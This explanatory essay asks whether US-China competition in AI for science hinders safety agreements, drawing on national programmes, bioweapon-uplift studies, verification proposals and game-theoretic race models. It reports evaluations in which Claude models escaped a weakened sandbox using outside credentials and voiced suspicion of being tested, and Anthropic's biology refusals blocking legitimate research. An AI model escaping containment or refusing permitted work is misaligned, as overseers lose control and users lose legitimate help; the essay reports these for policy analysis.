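# Does competition among states in AI for science hinder agreement on safety?

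## What is being raced for, and what an agreement would cover

AI for science is the use of AI systems to propose, run or analyse scientific research, such as drug design, materials discovery or fusion modelling. It became a matter of national policy in several countries in the second half of 2025. The newsletter essay *AI for Science* compares the plans that the United States, the United Kingdom and China released in that period, including the US Genesis Mission, and treats them as moves in a race. Researchers and some officials have argued that governments should agree on precautions against the dangers of advanced AI, but people disagree about whether the race hinders such agreements. Much depends on how far the race is a rivalry, meaning competition in which a government treats another state's gain as its own loss.

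Plenty of AI for science gives governments no reason for alarm. Google DeepMind and the US National Hurricane Center used DeepMind's weather model in 2025, and it predicted Hurricane Melissa's path better than both human experts and ensemble models, which combine many simulations. A good storm forecast in Florida does not leave China worse off. The same essay's main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which relies on an open collection of protein structures that scientists built over decades with public money.

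Work on the shells of viruses is harder to classify because it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and military or harmful ends. Gene therapies use a small virus called AAV (adeno-associated virus) to carry DNA into a patient's cells, and a model that predicts which altered versions of its protein shell will still work saves drug developers much trial and error. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, uses this kind of prediction to test whether a model could help to develop new biological weapons, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

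Separating the two uses hinders some legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's refusals in biology by about 85% because too many had blocked legitimate work, while virology and toxicology stayed off limits. The successor released in November still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). A government that imposed similar caution on its own laboratories would hinder their research in a similar way, and would notice if a rival's laboratories were not held back too.

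### The dangers at issue

Anthropic uses two thresholds to grade how much a model could help with biological and chemical weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, the company treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

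That is a reasonable sign that a leading developer takes the danger seriously, since the safeguards turn away paying customers, but it is weaker evidence of the danger itself. Anthropic describes the CB-1 label as conservative and concedes that nobody can say for certain whether a model passes the threshold. Its judgment on CB-2 rests largely on human testers. Biology experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1, which Opus 5.5 closely resembles in this area. They gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated a Claude model as the equal of a world-leading specialist. The testers complained that the model guessed doses, made scaling errors by factors of ten and offered few new ideas. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR want Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.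 *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company says it blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported such weapons.

The best experiment on novices points to a smaller effect, with wide error bars. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the procedures. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, with harmless AAV as the product, and the main measure was whether participants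 completed three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots finished all three tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

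The trial could have missed a real effect. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, which are now several generations old. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides no evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams. The uncertainty itself matters for diplomacy, because a government that doubts the danger has little reason to give anything up for protection against it, whatever it thinks of its rivals.

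A separate danger is that autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long sequences of actions with little supervision, can do damage that nobody ordered. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and an agent could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The decline is encouraging, but the newest models also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, which makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. An agent that escapes onto the internet can reach foreign computers as easily as domestic ones, so its accidents can become diplomatic incidents.

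The danger most closely tied to the race is AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has a category for systems that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress might upset "the global balance of power". Its examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace of development that it could attribute to AI. How far its models are below that threshold is disputed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 stays below the threshold, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI is speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. METR's estimate is for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability.

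Neither Washington nor Beijing gains if an amateur makes a pathogen or an AI agent gets out of control, so both could guard against these dangers and go on competing. Faster research, though also a danger, is the goal of the national programmes, so an agreement that slowed it would restrain the competition itself.

### A ladder of safety regimes

A safety regime is any standing arrangement between states to reduce dangers from AI. The possibilities can be ranked in five levels, from lowest to highest: talks, a channel for reporting incidents, shared testing methods, common rules, and verified limits on development.

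Talks take up officials' time and draw some criticism at home, but otherwise do a competitor little harm. Exchanging facts carries more risk. *The Closing Window* (2026), a proposal for how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would prepare for later inspection and let each side judge whether the other is nearing something catastrophic. But the same facts would interest a rival's military planners, and the side that is behind would learn how far it has to go.

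An incident channel lets one government warn another that an AI system has caused harm or nearly done so. The United States and China announced one in September 2026. Diplomats class it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Such a channel needs groundwork to be useful in practice. *Physical AI* (2026), which considers AI in machines that act in the physical world, lists common incident categories, compatible event records, reliable identification of models and cross-border safety notices. A state that reports an incident mostly risks embarrassment, but the report may also disclose information about the system that failed. *Physical AI* therefore proposes testing whether investigators can trace an incident across borders without exposing sensitive information unnecessarily.

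The need for secrecy is a serious obstacle to sharing testing methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines how joint safety research might advance a rival's capabilities, leak sensitive information or give the rival an opening to do harm. It finds a risk of leaks in tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For example, one of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade the screening gene-synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous viruses. Anyone who receives that test and its answer key also learns something about how to beat the screening. Tests of whether an agent respects its sandbox look easier to share, though they too can reveal weaknesses.

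Common rules would oblige each government to hold its own developers to the same precautions, such as checking who a user is before letting a model help with virology. These precautions would mean some lost research, and a side that enforces them would lose more than a side that only announces them. On the lower rungs of the ladder, a state whose partner acts in bad faith loses information or face. From common rules upward, it loses ground in the race. In game theory, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ in whether each side would cheat regardless or only if it expected the other to.

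Verified limits cap what states may build and let each state check that the others comply. *The Closing Window* outlines a version with thresholds on the computing power used for training, hardware concentrated in fewer places, restrictions on research, and international verification. A competing state would forgo progress and expose itself to inspectors. Inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may reveal secrets that the inspecting side can exploit, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

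It is also unclear how well the checking would work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and monitoring AI chips, relies on a single analysis for its claim that a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can be detected. It leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement and what would happen after a violation. It also warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles may limit checking before technical ones do.

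### Three claims, and the opposite one

"Rivalry hinders agreement" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would refute each.

The boldest claim is that rivalry prevents any agreement. If that is true, rivals will sign no substantive agreement until relations improve, so even one effective agreement signed during a period of high tension would be strong evidence against the claim.

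A more moderate claim is that rivalry leaves states willing to talk and set up hotlines but not to accept limits on what they can build. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 counts against this claim. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their capabilities to launch nuclear weapons, with elaborate verification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START as perhaps the closest precedent for a treaty on AI.

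The remaining claim is that rivals can reach strong agreements but have trouble keeping them. New START, a later successor to START, lends this some support. The parties extended the treaty by five years, but Russia suspended its participation before the extension ended, alleging American non-compliance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a theoretical argument about AI, modeling a pause in frontier AI between a leader and a follower. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side would have less time to respond. In Gan's worked example, the pause is sustainable until month 18.9. Verified, matched safety research on both sides extends this to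 month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Because the growth of computing power is what makes cooperation harder to sustain, a pause could fail even if the rivals had grown no more hostile since signing.

The opposite claim is that rivalry creates the need for agreement, since friendly states don't need to negotiate over how many missiles they aim at each other. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former US diplomat and a critic of the "AI race" framing, credits the space race with ultimately bringing about international agreements such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. That treaty came two years before the moon landing, while the race was still on. This shows that states can reach agreements while they compete, though one case cannot show that the competition caused the treaty.

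Comparing how many agreements tense and relaxed pairs of states sign would be a misleading way to judge whether rivalry hinders agreement. Suppose two states sign when the value of an agreement, V, exceeds the obstacles to it, C. Intense rivalry raises C, through mistrust and the fear of falling behind, but it also raises V, because the dangers of an unrestrained race are greater. The comparison captures only the net effect on V − C, so a correlation of zero could mean that rivalry has no influence or that it has two strong influences that cancel out. Many relaxed pairs also have no agreement only because they never needed one, which distorts the comparison further. Cause can also run backwards, because a treaty that works may calm the rivalry. A frightening accident may affect both, pushing governments to negotiate while souring relations between them.

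Better evidence comes from examining which terms the parties refused in particular negotiations and on what grounds, and from comparing how the same rivals treated different technologies. If two hostile states accept limits on one weapon and reject them on another in the same decade, hostility alone cannot explain the difference.

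## What governments fund and say: the incentives to compete

Programmes, budgets and speeches are the most direct public evidence of why governments compete in AI for science, although officials write and speak with an audience in mind. The fullest record covers the US Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" and calls for a national effort as urgent and ambitious as the Manhattan Project. The accompanying *Fact Sheet* (White House, 2025) adds the aim "to win and stay ahead in the AI race".

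Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission does not name a rival, but observers have linked it to competition with China. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) places it within a low-regulation strategy to keep American companies ahead of China. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise describes it as an attempt to restore US technological leadership against China. It also says the administration believes AI can reverse a worldwide decline in breakthroughs per dollar of research spending, a motive unrelated to China.

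The order puts the Department of Energy in charge of a shared platform that joins government supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models trained on those datasets, and robotic laboratories. AI agents are supposed to test hypotheses and automate much of the routine work of research. The priority fields include biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science and semiconductors.

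Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the Genesis Mission, says that the United States spends $1 trillion a year on research and development and that he wants to double the productivity and impact of that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. This is the mission's best-known goal, but it does not appear in the order. It comes from an Energy Department press release, which McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. CSIS notes that there is no agreed way to define and track research output. Without one, it will be hard to tell whether the mission has met its goal or whether the United States is ahead of other countries.

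Gil's department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in the first year. In October 2026 it awarded $159 million to 12 second-phase projects, listed in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will build a detailed simulation of a fusion device. Others will look for geothermal energy, speed up calculations in particle physics and design microchips that survive in space. Most of this work would be worth doing even without competition from China. Another project will expand the database of RNA structures fivefold to help develop hardier crops and useful microbes. Its title includes "Secure AI Advantage for the Bioeconomy", a phrase that may have been chosen more to win the grant than to describe the biology.

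The order contains many security requirements, including vetting of users, cybersecurity standards, and compliance with classification and export-control rules. The word "safety" does not appear in it, and the annual report it requires need not cover accidents or misuse, though national laboratories already have their own safety rules. CSIS warns that models trained on sensitive federal data could leak dual-use findings, and finds no framework in the order for balancing security against openness. LawAI, a legal research group, is more hopeful and considers the mission a good opportunity to modernise oversight of dual-use research.

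### What Congress has granted

Budgets are better evidence of motive than speeches, because money spent on one thing is not available for another. The Genesis Mission order came with no new funds. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion for the mission. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum spoke of winning "the global race for AI". The money comes from existing agencies, including NASA and the National Science Foundation, according to Kovac's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). At a hearing, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that total federal funding for research would fall in 2027. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing power and access to models, according to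 FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for an Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing. Both chambers rejected the request. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* helps to explain why by showing that the White House had planned to take the money from the Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's basic physical research. The House bill gave the new office nothing and the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $1.39 billion more than the White House wanted. The Senate's draft sets a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices. As of late November 2026, Congress had not passed a budget for the mission, and a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 was keeping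 the department at the previous year's funding levels.

Lawmakers do not oppose the mission. Tom Cole, who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, praised the House bill for supporting it, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, but the House refused to let a new office take money from an old one. Still, Congress would probably provide more than $467.8 million if it took the Manhattan Project comparison literally. The administration's budget would cut American science overall, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of Chinese science unless officials expect AI to make up for the cuts. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

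Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding" and that its supporters must make the case for more. Talk of a race is one way to make that case, so some of the rhetoric is probably aimed at appropriators and would be just as strong if nobody in the administration worried about China. The same goes for companies that ask for lighter rules or government contracts.

### Other national programmes

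Britain published its AI for science strategy a few days before Trump signed his order. The strategy came with £137 million in funding and is closely tied to the country's industrial strategy. *AI for Science* judges it far more comprehensive than the American order. Britain has also commissioned a supercomputer, Isambard-AI, that is ten times faster than the country's next-fastest, and has paid for nine-month projects to develop "AI scientists".

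China's main document is the AI Plus plan of 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy and makes science and technology one of six key sectors. It calls for large scientific models, better research facilities and faster progress from the laboratory to finished products, to benefit fields including biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G. The central government sets targets, such as 70% use of AI in each sector by 2027, and leaves provinces and cities to meet them. Beijing's municipal government had already published its own AI for science strategy in July 2025. CSIS expected the next national five-year plan to maintain the emphasis on science.

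| | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Genesis Mission | AI for Science strategy | Science section of the AI Plus plan |
| Sum | Over $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from industry | £137 million | None given |
| Aim | Double the productivity of research within a decade | Strengthen science and industry together | Speed up discovery and its use in products |
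| Rival named | None in the order; officials elsewhere name China | None in the account by *AI for Science* | None |
| Safety or international provision | Security vetting; foreign collaboration "to the extent appropriate" | None in the account by *AI for Science* | Study of AI's effects on ethics and human judgment; "open and shared" datasets |

The American and Chinese sums are not comparable, because the American figure combines several agencies' money with donated computing, while Chinese provinces and cities pay for much of what Beijing orders. The Chinese column also relies on a machine translation, and *AI for Science* acknowledges that its author has only a hazy picture of what is happening in China. He used to work in government and warns against taking any such plan at face value. He argues that a strategy document permits officials to act but achieves little without money and staff.

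Other governments have similar ambitions for AI in general. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the European Commission's plan to make the EU "a global leader" in AI and a Japanese law to promote AI research and use. Several countries can be global leaders at once, so the European goal doesn't require the EU to come first.

### Why governments want to compete

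Economic growth is the most widely shared motive. Britain links its strategy to industrial policy, Gil talks about the return on a trillion dollars, and the Chinese plan devotes as much space to using discoveries as to making them. Wanting growth gives governments little reason to fear each other's success, but it gives them a reason to dislike safety rules that slow research, whether or not other countries are competing.

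Military benefits are more divisive. The Energy Department's web page for *The Genesis Mission* (2025) lists national security among its goals, alongside "energy dominance" and discovery science. The US defence department expects to commit more than $200 million to the mission in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to GovConWire. The department's main project under the mission is a "Digital Biosecurity Forge" with Lawrence Livermore, a national laboratory that also designs nuclear weapons. *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) says the bill would make the Energy Department more focused on nuclear weapons, AI and computing than ever before. A foreign government could not easily tell from these documents how much of the mission is civilian, and would be prudent to assume that the military share is large. Chinese officials also link AI to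 military power. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in 2023 that military AI might transform warfare, and urged states not to use it to seek hegemony.

Signs that governments seek prestige are easy to find, but it is hard to judge how much prestige matters. Members of the administration have compared the Genesis Mission to the Apollo programme as well as the Manhattan Project, and Kratsios told Congress that he wants "the premier AI for science ecosystem in the world". Xi Jinping ordered Chinese officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. A government that wants to be first for the sake of being first treats a rival's gain as a loss, but a leader can also gain prestige by signing a treaty.

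Both sides fear dependence on others. Abiri quotes Xi telling the Politburo in April 2025 that China must master high-end chips and basic software, and Zhang accusing "a certain developed country" of obstructing others' technological development. That complaint has some basis in American export controls on advanced chips. The United States worries about minerals. One of the October awards is for extracting rare earths from domestic sources, and Cole praised the House bill for reducing reliance on foreign supply. This fear can directly hinder a safety agreement. The country with the most chips might see a cap on computing power as a sensible precaution, while the country behind it could see an attempt to make the gap permanent.

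Governments also want to control data. Trump's order describes the federal government's scientific datasets as the world's largest such collection and restricts who may use them. The restrictions may be reasonable, but CSIS notes that many large scientific projects depend on foreign partners and on data that cross borders. Abiri cites India's finance ministry, which asked employees to avoid both ChatGPT, an American tool, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, so its caution cannot come from rivalry with either country alone. Guarding data would still complicate any agreement that requires states to share information about their systems.

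Governments also compete because they fear that rivals will not match their restraint. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had hampered American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not." Abiri shows that Sacks dismissed the possibility too quickly. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before release, and one assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But the rules are partly about political content, and a company can pass a check on "core socialist values" without showing that its model refuses to help with a pathogen. Sacks could fairly reply that China was restraining its companies for different reasons.

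Diplomacy has the best chance of easing a state's fear that its rival is acting in bad faith, because inspectors can provide reassurance. Inspections can't remove a state's desire for military superiority.

### Competition among allies

Britain and the United States compete too, but American officials do not describe British discoveries as threats. American officials and companies work with British laboratories, and Gil promises the mission's tools to "collaborators around the world". Trump's order also directs his science adviser to seek opportunities for international collaboration. It does not limit these to allies, although its vetting and export-control rules would presumably keep out most Chinese institutions.

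Allies can still weaken each other's rules. Abiri cites a survey in which 43% of British technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, with much of the capital and many of the companies going to the United States. He also reports that British ministers delayed an AI bill partly for fear that strict rules would scare off investors. US Vice President Vance added to the pressure at the 2025 Paris AI summit, where he warned against excessive regulation and told European allies not to partner with authoritarian regimes.

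Governments can be tempted to offer companies lighter rules even without fear of attack, because a country can lose a company to a friend as easily as to an enemy. Ending the rivalry between the United States and China would therefore not remove that temptation. In that rivalry, unlike the others, each side also fears what the other would do with a lead. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he said that if China pulled away, "then nothing else would matter", according to ChinaTechNews's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race* (2026).

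### The case that racing erodes safeguards

Abiri argues that governments have convinced themselves that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and can repair the damage afterwards, a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice. When every country reasons this way, each removes its own safeguards and all of them become less safe.

He gives extensive evidence of American rhetoric. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. OpenAI told the government that state regulations could undermine national security. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose to China. The moratorium never became law, which suggests that the argument about competition with China is influential but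 can be defeated.

China relaxed its rules more modestly. A draft of the 2023 rules on generative AI would have required licences for all such services. To support the industry, Beijing dropped this requirement from the final version, along with an unrealistic demand that output be truthful, but kept the security assessments and content controls.

Abiri then tests three assumptions on which the sacrifice depends, one of which is that a lead will last. He cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI and more than ten times the private investment. Ideas spread through published models, job changes and leaks, so a country that gives up safeguards for speed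 may gain a lead of only a few months.

These figures are old, and some of them make his case look stronger than it is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but by then the leading models were scoring close to the maximum, where gaps shrink even if the difference in ability does not. A lead in hardware may also last longer than a lead in models. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, although he has an interest in believing that American controls work.

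Another assumption is that safeguards slow companies down enough to matter. Abiri answers that good regulation often speeds them up. British financial firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision reached the market faster and attracted more investment, and median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. This is his weakest argument, because the financial firms that completed their tests were probably better than average to begin with, and drug companies must still wait for a review even when it is faster. Anthropic's experience with its own safeguards clearly shows the burden they impose in biology. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules, such as the Dodd-Frank banking law, can do real harm.

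The third assumption is that winning the race makes a country safer on balance. Abiri replies that racing would spread tools for cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, help more groups make biological weapons later, and could in the long run produce systems that nobody controls. This argument is stronger, since a country that stops screening DNA orders exposes its own population first.

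Abiri may be wrong about what causes weak safeguards. He says that the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories. If so, the race is partly an excuse. The same companies would fight the same rules with other arguments if there were less rivalry, and rivalry would deserve less of the blame than his title implies. He is more persuasive on international rules, where the objections he describes do depend on rivalry. He reports that American officials reject a global pause or strict caps on advanced models on the grounds that authoritarian competitors would ignore them, and that Beijing opposes any framework that might contain China's progress.

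### The case for safety through a lead

On November 20, 2026, after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. He said this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

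There are serious arguments for seeking a lead in AI. If dangerous models are coming anyway, defenders need stronger ones to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. A country with a comfortable lead can also delay a release for more testing, which a country in second place may feel unable to do. Some political scientists hold that peace is most likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the stronger side doesn't need to fight and the weaker side would be foolish to. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously also favor staying ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned Congress in 2023 of grave threats from AI and argued in the same testimony that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

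The advice cannot work for both countries. If officials in Beijing find the reasoning equally convincing, each side will speed up to avoid being second, and neither will have the lead that was supposed to give it time for caution. A lead also does not protect a country against accidents at home. An American agent that escapes its sandbox is just as dangerous when the best Chinese agent is a year behind. And if Abiri is right that leads in models last only months, the leader must use its advantage to build working defences very quickly. Bessent's argument is strongest for cyberattacks, where a few months' warning may be enough to repair software, and much weaker for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes longer to produce and distribute than a software patch.

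A government can want both to lead and to reach agreement. Bessent made his September remark at an event held by Breitbart, a right-wing news outlet. On November 10 he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries must reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later he insisted that competition had "nothing to do" with the understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions. He may have changed his mind since September or adapted his remarks to each audience. Either way, his Breitbart remarks alone were a poor guide to what he would say in November.

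Trump's position in September 2026 is more revealing because he cited competition as a reason not to add new guardrails. He agreed with Xi to set up the channel for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to go further because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That is close to the moderate claim that rivals will accept hotlines but not limits. But this was one remark, and his administration also opposes AI regulation at home, so he might have resisted new guardrails even without a rival. China's reasons are harder to check because, as Abiri notes, Beijing holds no open hearings on its AI rules, and scholars have to infer its motives from public statements and successive drafts.

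## What models of races predict

Trump's stated reason for resisting new guardrails leaves open what he would do if China verifiably adopted the same ones. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help analyse such cases. A modeller writes down each side's options and how much it values each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no side could do better by changing only its own choice.

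### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and several later models build on or challenge it. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

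For example, a team with a capability of 0.8 that chooses a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with a capability of 0.6 that chooses a safety level of 0.2 and scores 0.4. The winner's low safety level leaves the world with an 80% chance of disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e = 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

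In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose that n teams all choose safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut raises the risk of disaster by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

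Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where everyone knows everything. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
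| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because a team that was unlikely to win anyway has less to lose by skimping on safety. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because then only weak teams skimp on safety. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, since a weak team rarely beats four others. A wider range of capability also reduces the danger, because a team then gains relatively little by skimping on safety.

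Surprisingly, the race is always safest when competitors don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. At full enmity (e = 1), it is at least as dangerous when they know everyone's capabilities as when each knows only its own. When all capabilities are known, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, because with any more caution its rival would find it worthwhile to overtake. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Against a milder rival (e = 0.5), it could choose 0.6.

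That result would weigh against proposals that the United States and China tell each other how capable their internal AI systems are. But it assumes that the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a higher score only improves a state's odds. The paper uses "decisiveness" to mean how strongly a higher score improves those odds. Decisiveness is low when researchers must search through many ideas to find one that works, and high when a new technology is a small step from an existing one. In the paper's main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous beyond that. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners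 on safety to get ahead.

Neither model lets a state respond to what its rival did last year. Stafford and Trager (2022) object that such models therefore miss one of the main benefits of information, that it lets states detect and punish cheating. They also doubt that anyone yet knows exactly what it would take to outdo a rival in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. If Washington and Beijing exchanged information, each would probably have only a rough idea of the gap between them, so they seem unlikely to gain the precise knowledge that makes a close race so dangerous in the 2013 model.

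### How much trust restraint requires

The table gives invented payoffs for a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. Higher numbers are better for the government making the choice.

| What happens | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains and so do all the others | 4 | 3 |
| It restrains but another state races | 0 | 0 |
| It races while all the others restrain | 3 | 5 |
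| It races and so does another state | 2 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, let p be the probability that all the others restrain. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore better when 4p > 2 + p, or p > 2/3. A government facing one rival can expect to do better by restraining only if it believes the rival is more than 2/3 likely to restrain too.

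The requirement gets stricter with more rivals. If four rivals decide independently, the chance that all of them show restraint is the fourth power of the chance that each one does, so each must be about 90% likely to show restraint. If each is only 80% likely to, the chance that all four do is 41%, and racing is the better choice even though each rival would probably have kept its word.

The assumption that states act independently is pessimistic, because governments watch each other and allies often move together. If the United States could commit Britain and Japan as well as itself, China would face something closer to one rival than three. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge so that there are fewer of them, and an alliance with common rules might have some of the same effect. But several American laboratories compete with each other as well as with Chinese ones,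 so a deal between the two governments would do little unless each could make its own companies comply.

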